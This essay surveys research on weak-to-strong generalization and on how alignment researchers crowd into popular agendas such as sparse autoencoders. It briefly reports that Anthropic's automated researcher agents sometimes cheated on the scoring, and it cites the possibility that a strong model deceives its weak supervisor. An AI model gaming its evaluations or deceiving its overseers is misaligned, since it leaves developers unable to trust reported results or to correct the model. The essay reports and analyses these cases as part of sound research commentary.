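The Superalignment team ran the program. OpenAI had announced the team in mid-2023 with a pledge of 20% of the company's computing power over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after the departure of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both of whom had co-written the weak-to-strong paper (The Next Web, *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*). Leike, who now leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI.

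This was about two months after applicants should have heard back. OpenAI had planned to give grantees office hours with its researchers and a shared online workspace, but it is unclear how much of that survived. It had also hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well, but there seems to have been no second round. In its 2025 review, Arb Research wrote that the team had no named successor.

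OpenAI has since funded outside alignment research in other ways. On 19 February 2026 it committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created, as Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) reported. According to the Institute, that was £5.6 million of a £27 million total. The Institute received over 800 applications in the first round and announced 60 grantees. In April, OpenAI (2026) opened a fellowship for outside researchers and named seven priority areas, including robustness and the oversight of AI agents. Weak-to-strong generalization wasn't one of them, so a researcher who took up the agenda in 2024 hoping for steady support from OpenAI would have been disappointed.

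### When should a student beat its teacher?

Researchers kept publishing on weak-to-strong generalization anyway. A handful of the follow-ups and their reference lists include about 30 distinct papers on the effect from between February 2024 and July 2026, and there are certainly more. Sorted roughly by title, 13 propose a training method, 12 are mainly theory and 5 examine limits or risks.

Theorists had to explain why a student that learns to copy its teacher wouldn't copy the mistakes too. Suppose a teacher labels 100 positive film reviews and gets 30 wrong at random. If the student already groups these reviews together, it can't find any pattern in the errors, so it learns the majority label and gets all 100 right. But suppose the 30 errors are the sarcastic reviews, and the student can recognise sarcasm. It can then learn to label sarcastic positive reviews negative, repeating the teacher's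 mistakes. Burns and colleagues had found signs of this in early experiments, in which students did better when the teacher's errors were hard to imitate.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), by Lang and colleagues, was one of the first attempts to make such ideas precise. Researchers now distinguish two effects, which *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) calls pseudo-label correction and coverage expansion. In the first, the student corrects the teacher's wrong labels, and in the second, it learns to handle kinds of examples that the teacher's labels didn't cover.

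*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on Lang and colleagues' framework and examines which data produces the effect. Some examples contain both an easy pattern that the teacher can use and a harder one that only the student can learn. The teacher labels these examples correctly using the easy pattern, and the student learns the hard pattern from them. The student can then handle examples that contain only the hard pattern. It should gain more when the data includes more examples with both patterns.

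Another group of papers asks how large the gain is. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, compares their results to Pythagoras's theorem. Assume that the student is able to represent the correct answers, and that a blend of any two functions it can learn is also one it can learn. Training finds the learnable function closest to the teacher's labels. In squared error, the result is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

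If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the student disagrees with the teacher by 0.09, the student's error is at most 0.16. A student that agrees with its teacher on everything has no guaranteed gain, which matches a PGR of 0. The bound is appealing because researchers can measure the disagreement without knowing the correct answers. But they need those answers to check the first assumption, and the second generally fails when they retrain a whole neural network.

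*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for a different measure of error. It also concludes that the teacher must be fairly accurate and well calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train for too long, which agrees with what Burns and colleagues saw on chatbot preferences. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026) examines the role of the student's earlier training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026) treats the effect as drawing out features the student already has, and one of its lemmas shows that training strengthens the right feature if the student's initial overlap with it is above a minimum.

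Papers in this part of the literature did build on each other. Later ones adopted earlier frameworks and relaxed their assumptions, and a reader in 2026 can say much more precisely than Burns and colleagues could when the effect should occur. But Burns and colleagues had already suggested the central idea, that the teacher merely elicits what the student knows. They had also asked why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks. Possible explanations from the theories include too few overlapping examples and errors that are too easy to copy, but choosing between them would take measurements on real preference data.

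### New recipes

Sang and colleagues tried to improve the teacher by combining several weak models. If three teachers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. Small models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain should be smaller. Sang and colleagues tested the method on SciQ, a set of science questions. Burns and colleagues had said that SciQ's questions probably appeared in some form in GPT-4's original training data, which makes SciQ a poor stand-in for knowledge that no human has written down.

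Other authors had models debate each other to help the teacher, used a mixture of specialised teachers, or changed the rule by which the student learns. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) compares two standard penalties for differing from the teacher. The usual one, forward KL, is large when the student gives almost no probability to an answer that the teacher rates as plausible. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the teacher's most probable answers, so it should pick up fewer of the teacher's doubtful labels. Four months later, *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) extended the comparison to a wider family of penalties that includes both. Variants were still appearing in July 2026, when *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) came out.

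It is hard to tell whether these improvements are cumulative. One paper reports on science questions, another on school mathematics and another on images. Each uses its own teacher and student, and PGRs from different pairs of models can't be compared directly. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) suggests that much remained undone. It examines a popular approach in which the strong model improves the weak labels before they are used for training, and finds a substantial gap between what current methods achieve and what should be possible.

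### Does the setup resemble people supervising superhuman AI?

Burns and colleagues raised the main objections themselves. A future model will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. As in the sarcastic-review case, the student could then learn the pattern in the errors. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes, and larger students copied their teachers' errors less than smaller ones did. The experiment may therefore make the problem look easier than it is.

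The setup may also overstate how well the method works, because people can already do all the tasks. GPT-4 had probably seen humans solve similar problems, whereas nobody can show a model superhuman answers to learn from. To partly address this, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier to teach a model that had learned only from unlabeled images. The model still did much better than the classifier.

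At Burns's talk, an audience member asked whether one could ignore the weak labels. Burns answered that prompting the model directly is competitive for the very largest models but much worse for smaller ones, and he expected it to stop working in the future. If it is this easy to elicit the largest models' knowledge, recovering it with weak labels is less impressive than a PGR of 80% suggests.

Another listener asked how anyone would know that a student had generalised correctly if nobody could check its answers, a problem the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) also raises. Burns suggested examining whether several quite different generalisations would fit the labels equally well, in which case nobody should trust the result, but left that mostly to future work. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raises a worse possibility, that a strong model may deceive the weak model supervising it and could look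 well taught on everything its supervisor understands.

Burns and colleagues proposed direct tests of the analogy, such as having eight- or nine-year-olds label data for the strongest models and seeing whether the results look similar. They also suggested training a chatbot against a reward model built from weak labels, to see whether it exploits the reward model's errors. None of the 30 or so titles mentions human supervisors, though a title is weak evidence of what a paper contains. A year after the original paper, *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) still described OpenAI's study as very preliminary.

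The way OpenAI recruited may explain some of this. Burns told an audience of machine-learning researchers that the problem needed little computing power, resembled ordinary machine learning more than any other alignment work did, and was interesting even to people who didn't care about alignment. All of that was true, and it seems to have brought in people who wanted to know when a student can outperform its teacher. It is less natural for them to ask whether a small model is a good substitute for a person, and that question is harder to turn into a paper. Arb Research's 2025 category on having AI solve alignment lists 12 outputs, only two of which are papers with the term in their titles.

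### From 0.23 to 0.97, and then to a real model

The most informative test came from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), whose main purpose was to find out whether AI can do alignment research. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods from earlier work. With a small Qwen model as the teacher and a larger one as the student, they reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat data. That is sobering after more than two years of new methods, since Burns and colleagues had reached roughly 0.2 to 0.3 on chatbot preferences with their extra training on text. The models and data differ, and two people can't thoroughly test a literature in a week, but a dependable improvement from the follow-ups should have been easier to find.

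Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five more days and raised the PGR to 0.97. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, less than a fifth of the smallest ordinary grant OpenAI offered in 2023. Much of the human effort on new recipes now looks replaceable, at least where a computer can score the result. Anthropic reported that the agents sometimes cheated on the scoring in ways it hadn't expected, and concluded that the hard part is now designing tests that agents can improve on without overfitting.

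The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains vanished in production. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* puts the improvement on Claude Sonnet, a commercial model, at half a point, which wasn't statistically significant. This is the closest thing to a negative verdict on the agenda, but it is narrow because it concerns a method that AI agents had tuned on two small models, and another method might have done better. It does show that a nearly perfect PGR on a benchmark is weak evidence that a method will help a developer, much as reconstruction error had misled researchers about sparse autoencoders.

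Nobody has shown whether weak-to-strong training works for supervising systems beyond human ability. The basic effect is well established, since student models have outperformed their weaker teachers with many kinds of model and data. No developer appears to have said that it uses the technique to align a product. The long wait for a practical test is harder to excuse than the lack of a verdict. The first negative result for sparse autoencoders on a practical task took 11 months, while the comparable result for weak-to-strong training took more than two years. Any company with a preference dataset and two sizes of model could have run a similar test in 2024.

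Anthropic has already moved its automated researchers on to other tasks. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described having Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks that directly measure failures such as deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks.

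## What would the researchers in a surge otherwise have done?

How much effort a surge wastes depends on what the researchers in it would otherwise have done. Some would have worked on another alignment agenda, some would have worked outside alignment, and some would have had no research job. Suppose 100 people join a popular agenda and each produces 2 points of useful work a year, while each would have produced 3 points on a neglected agenda. If all of them would otherwise have joined the neglected agenda, the surge reduces useful work by 100 points a year. If only 30 would have, and the rest would have done nothing for alignment, the surge adds 110 points a year. It breaks even when about 67 would have joined the neglected agenda.

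Work outside alignment also has some value. A recruit who leaves medical research is a loss to medicine. But if a recruit would otherwise have spent the year making commercial models more capable, people who think those models are improving too fast may see no loss.

Nobody has measured that share for SAEs or for weak-to-strong generalization, so people have mostly argued from what they have seen of the field.

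### Looking under the streetlight

In a much-discussed forum postmortem, an alignment researcher argued that most of the field chooses problems because they are easy to make progress on. The researcher compared this to the joke about a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

It describes two hypothetical newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. She correctly concludes that she has no way to make progress, and leaves for policy-related work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge, and produces some small but tangible results. Funders can see Bob's progress but can't easily tell whether it matters, so they keep paying him. Over time, most of the people left in the field resemble Bob.

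This explains how a crowd could form without anyone intending it. It doesn't show that the crowd is working on the wrong problems, and the essay grants that the easy problems could be the right ones. One commenter thought the example was unfair to both agendas, since no theoretical argument has ruled out either, and Alice may have given up at the first difficulty. Another said that many of the agendas leading researchers pursued in 2018 have since made little progress, and guessed that stubbornness had wasted about as much effort as streetlighting.

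The essay is also weaker evidence of displaced work than it seems. Its author thinks that the core problems require roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, and that most recruits don't have it. If so, most of the people who took up SAEs would have got nowhere on the core problems. The author also partly exempted interpretability in the comments, saying that 90% of it is bad but that it might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

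On this view, the real loss would be the few people who could have done the harder work. A physics doctoral student wrote in the comments that the only way they knew to enter the field was to apply to MATS, the training program, which sounded likely to lead them to easier problems instead. Some commenters recommended it anyway, but another warned that it would use up the student's motivation and put them under pressure to do fashionable work long afterwards. A defender of MATS answered that mentoring and criticism from peers are very valuable to newcomers, but agreed that trainees shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some of them to have a year or two to explore.

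Working outside the surge also had risks. One commenter had spent months at a time on the hard problems, isolated and unfunded, and had burned out every time. If most researchers in the surge would otherwise have worked this way, the surge displaced very little research.

There are other explanations for why so few people do theoretical work. One commenter blamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered the mathematical study of intelligent agents and then more or less declared defeat, leading many people to dismiss the whole approach. Another complained that a popular introductory course had dropped its unit on the subject. Both would have kept people away from theory even if nobody had worked on SAEs.

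### A critic who named the alternative

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote that a decade of substantial effort on interpretability had produced returns that were "roughly nonexistent". In the same article, which is quoted in the forum post *SAE vs. RepE*, Hendrycks warned against investing so much in unlikely ideas that better ones get too little. Hendrycks prefers representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns across many neurons and change a model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing those patterns.

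Hendrycks has also called the disappointment entirely foreseeable. Unlike most critics of SAEs, who spoke up only after the results came in, he had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021 because of these doubts. But leaving a topic off a list is a vague forecast, and alignment researchers had not yet taken up SAEs in 2021.

AxBench offers Hendrycks some support, because difference in means, the simple method that beat SAEs, takes a similar approach to representation engineering. But prompting steered models much better than either difference in means or SAEs, so the comparison is not strong evidence for the neglected agenda. Hendrycks also has a stake in the outcome, since the article describes his group's successes with representation engineering.

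The claim that the returns were nonexistent is too strong. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the test on harmful prompts, in which SAEs did worse than linear probes, made the probes look practically useful. A company could run a probe on everything and use an expensive monitor only for the most suspicious 1% of cases, which would cut monitoring costs about a hundredfold.

*SAE vs. RepE* questions why the two approaches couldn't coexist. They can, but as Hendrycks pointed out, people and money spent on one aren't available to the other. A reply to the post more usefully separated SAE projects by what they would add. It described applying SAEs to yet another model without a baseline as less interesting, but fixing a known fault or comparing SAEs with strong alternatives as still worthwhile. On that view, a researcher who arrived late might have done best to write a different SAE paper.

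### Does practical work crowd out science?

The opposite worry came up in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its turn toward practical tasks. The team chooses projects by asking how each will help and whether it will do so within about ten years. One commenter objected to this whole approach, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world. The commenter thought that a generation of safety researchers had settled for small reductions in risk and had stopped even trying to understand intelligence, but later clarified that this criticism was mainly of other parts of the field.

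This complaint doesn't fit well with Hendrycks's. SAEs attracted people partly because they promised a deep understanding of neural networks, the sort of ambition the commenter wanted to protect. Hendrycks thinks that ambition was misplaced from the start. Citing both complaints as evidence that the surge displaced better work combines opposite views about which work was better.

Another participant replied that most progress in the world comes from small steps, and that many researchers sincerely believe such steps can make AI much safer. DeepMind's team agreed that part of the field should do basic science, but expected too many people to choose it because they enjoy it. The team suggested that researchers following their curiosity should check after about two weeks whether they are making progress, and allowed longer for problems with slower feedback. That seems a reasonable rule for a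 three-month fellowship, but it would have been a bad one for Einstein, who took about ten years to get from a first inkling to a theory, as a commenter on the streetlight essay noted.

Each side in this exchange thought the work it preferred was neglected. The team said most interpretability researchers favoured curiosity-driven science, while its critic thought the field had mostly given up on science. Neither had counted how many researchers did each kind of work, and the team admitted that it found crowding hard to judge.

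There is a good case for working on problems that give quick feedback. Researchers can learn when they are wrong, and people reason badly through long chains of abstract argument without such checks. Funders can also tell whether a project is working. In another forum discussion, a researcher who often urges others toward harder problems said that interpretability is popular because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, whereas many directions that might matter more are "utterly soul grinding".

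This explains why people come, but it doesn't show that the right number have come. If every newcomer prefers quick feedback, too few people will work on problems where feedback is slow, even if everyone agrees that those problems matter. Kitcher's example is similar, in that the chemists all choose the better method and none works on the other.

### People who might never have come

Nanda gave 80,000 Hours the best argument that the surge displaced little other safety work. Interpretability fascinates technical people, it has good teaching materials, and beginners can start without much computing power. Nanda said this drew in many people who would not otherwise have worked on safety, possibly including Nanda. But the same appeal biases the field's choices, and Nanda thought it had led the field to systematically misallocate effort.

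The two effects involve different people. Researchers who came to alignment only because neural networks fascinate them take nothing from the other agendas, at least until they need mentors. But when researchers who had already decided to work on safety pick interpretability because it is more fun, the agenda they would otherwise have chosen loses them. Nanda advises people without a strong preference to choose a less crowded area.

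Nanda also thinks that safety researchers overestimate how easily people can switch between areas, and that he would have been much less effective in another one. In the example at the start, if the neglected agenda yields 3 points for people who suit it but only 1 for everyone else, moving a crowd of interpretability enthusiasts there would halve their output. But interviewer Rob Wiblin doubted that many 20-year-olds are strongly suited to one area of alignment and not to another. Nanda had no trial data, and suggested that people try several areas.

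Training programs' published outcomes don't show what trainees would otherwise have done. For example, 80% of earlier MATS trainees now work on AI safety, but many of them might have entered the field anyway. The figure also doesn't show how many still work on the agenda they trained in. Alumni counts from similar programs would have the same gaps.

The trainees' backgrounds offer a slightly better clue. In a reply to the streetlight essay, someone from MATS wrote that only about 20% of participants in its last four or so programs had been undergraduates, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Many of the professionals would most likely have stayed in their jobs. But they had applied for alignment training, so some would surely have found another way into the field.

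Individual careers show that skills can carry over. Cody Rushing trained under Nanda at MATS and now works full-time on AI control at Redwood Research. Kantamneni went from testing SAEs to working on Anthropic's auditing tool. Nanda recommends some interpretability even to people who are struggling to get into other areas, because they will pick up technical skills. But these are successes that people happened to mention, and we would need a list of everyone who took part in the surge to know how typical they are.

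Some researchers also take their training out of the field. Another participant in the discussion of interpretability's popularity was confident that a non-trivial fraction of young researchers choose it because it prepares them for well-paid jobs in ordinary machine learning. Others doubted that companies fund the work for this reason, but found it plausible that individuals choose it with such jobs in mind. In those cases, the surge may have funded training that employers outside the field now use.

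### What changing fields costs

A 2025 study in *Nature* found a "pivot penalty" across science and patents, in which the impact of new work falls as researchers move further from what they did before. This suggests that a surge in the wrong place could do lasting harm even if researchers leave as soon as the results disappoint.

In a report on an earlier version, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee praised the data and the breadth of the study but thought it under-explored the benefits of pivoting. Some of those benefits may take longer to appear. The referee also questioned the use of journals rather than fields to measure how far researchers had moved.

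That choice matters for alignment. Somebody who goes from SAEs to linear probes still writes for the same conferences, uses the same models and cites many of the same papers, so a measure based on journals would record almost no move. The penalty is more relevant to the physicists the streetlight essay proposes recruiting. It suggests that many of them will struggle at first, though a small chance of solving a neglected problem may be worth a worse publication record.

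Changing fields seems to hurt even people with little reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programs were less likely to get in if they were changing discipline. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. The paper also found suggestive evidence that a recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline removed about three quarters of the disadvantage at admission. A mentoring program can supply such a letter, which may be one of the more useful things it does for a newcomer from another field.

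The rise of deep learning is a fairly close counterexample. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, just before deep learning took over the field. They scored, from 0 to 100, how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones. From 2013 on, in years when a researcher's score was 10 points higher, they published about 0.3 more papers but ranked about 2 percentile points lower in citations. Before 2013, higher scores were not associated with lower citation ranks. Researchers who had already been successful were slower to change.

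So joining a crowd can benefit researchers when the crowd is right. Citations favour popular topics, but Bao and colleagues report that the result holds after they allow for this. The bigger problem is that deep learning is famous because it succeeded. A researcher who moved to another exciting method in 2013, and found five years later that a simple baseline outperformed it, would have gained little from the effort of switching.

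Leaving was probably easy for the people in the SAE surge. Most had arrived within the previous two years, and the natural next topics used the same skills. If so, the surge took up only a year or two of their careers.

### Mentors, computers and readers

A surge can displace other work even if none of its recruits would otherwise have worked on alignment, because they use resources that other researchers need. Experienced mentors may be the scarcest of these. Nanda takes about eight trainees every six months and had supervised around 50 by the time of the 80,000 Hours interview. He said that an area's growth often depends less on how many people want to join than on how many its mentors can take on.

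When nine good applicants want Nanda's eight places, the one who misses out is usually someone else who wants to do interpretability, since those places were never open to people who want to work on debate. A surge competes with other agendas for mentors mainly when a mentor changes topic. DeepMind's team changed topic when it took up SAEs and again when it gave them lower priority, and its trainees' options presumably changed each time.

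Computing power is easier to share. Most interpretability research needs little of it by industry standards, and anyone can reuse dictionaries like those in Gemma Scope. But if a company's safety budget is fixed, training large dictionaries leaves less computing power for its other safety research.

Readers' attention is harder to share. Nanda, who follows the field for a living, guessed that only about one in three of the interpretability papers that circulate on Twitter deserves attention, and that the people sharing them are not the ones who can tell which do. Every redundant paper takes time from reviewers, who must check it, and from readers, who must find out that it is redundant. People outside the surge also lose time, because they have to look through more papers to find any on their own topic.

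### When experiments become cheap

AI is changing which of these inputs is scarce. Suppose an experiment takes $20,000 of researchers' time, and 100 people each spend an hour reading the paper, at $100 an hour. If the paper is redundant, the experiment accounts for two thirds of the waste and the reading for one third. If AI agents can do the same experiment for $500, the reading accounts for 95% of a much smaller total. Anthropic's agents cost about $22.50 an hour when they worked on weak-to-strong generalization, so work that a computer can score could realistically become much cheaper.

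Duplicating an experiment then wastes little effort until somebody publishes the duplicate. The complaint that a surge uses up scarce researchers is also weaker, because one person with a few agents could work on the popular topic and test a neglected idea in the same month. By 2025, Nanda had already noticed that the latest group of trainees was notably more productive than earlier ones. Nanda's best guess was that language models were speeding them up, since the models help newcomers more than experts. If AI keeps making research labour cheaper, Nanda expects computing power to become the bottleneck.

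The number of papers on arXiv, the preprint server where most machine-learning researchers post their work before peer review, has grown enormously. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's published monthly totals and names AI tools as one cause of the increase.

| Month | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | – |
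| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, more than one for every five papers. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris called the limits a stopgap while the organisation improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

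Submissions rose anyway, to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This isn't very surprising, because the limit only affects the most prolific submitters. A hundred people working on one agenda could still post 2,400 papers a year, while the survey of SAE research found 66 for most of 2026.

The biologist Avasthi (2026) objected that the limit ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteer moderators have, even though AI has made it possible to answer a question in days. According to Avasthi, submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in the two years to September. Both sides agree that human attention is now the constraint, but they disagree about whether arXiv should ration papers to fit it.

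Limits on how many papers each author can submit count a careful replication the same as yet another variation on a training recipe. An author with three papers ready and room for two may well hold back the negative result, which is the paper that others in a surge most need to see, although alignment researchers can at least post it on a forum.

The evidence so far suggests that researchers are concentrating on established topics, even though unusual ideas have become easier to test. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports on a January 2026 study in which James Evans, who also co-wrote the study of large fields described earlier, and colleagues analysed 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, and their work favoured established fields over new ideas. Prolific scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, and established fields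 have more of the data that AI tools need. But if the pattern holds in alignment, researchers will use much of their extra capacity to write more papers on whatever is already popular.
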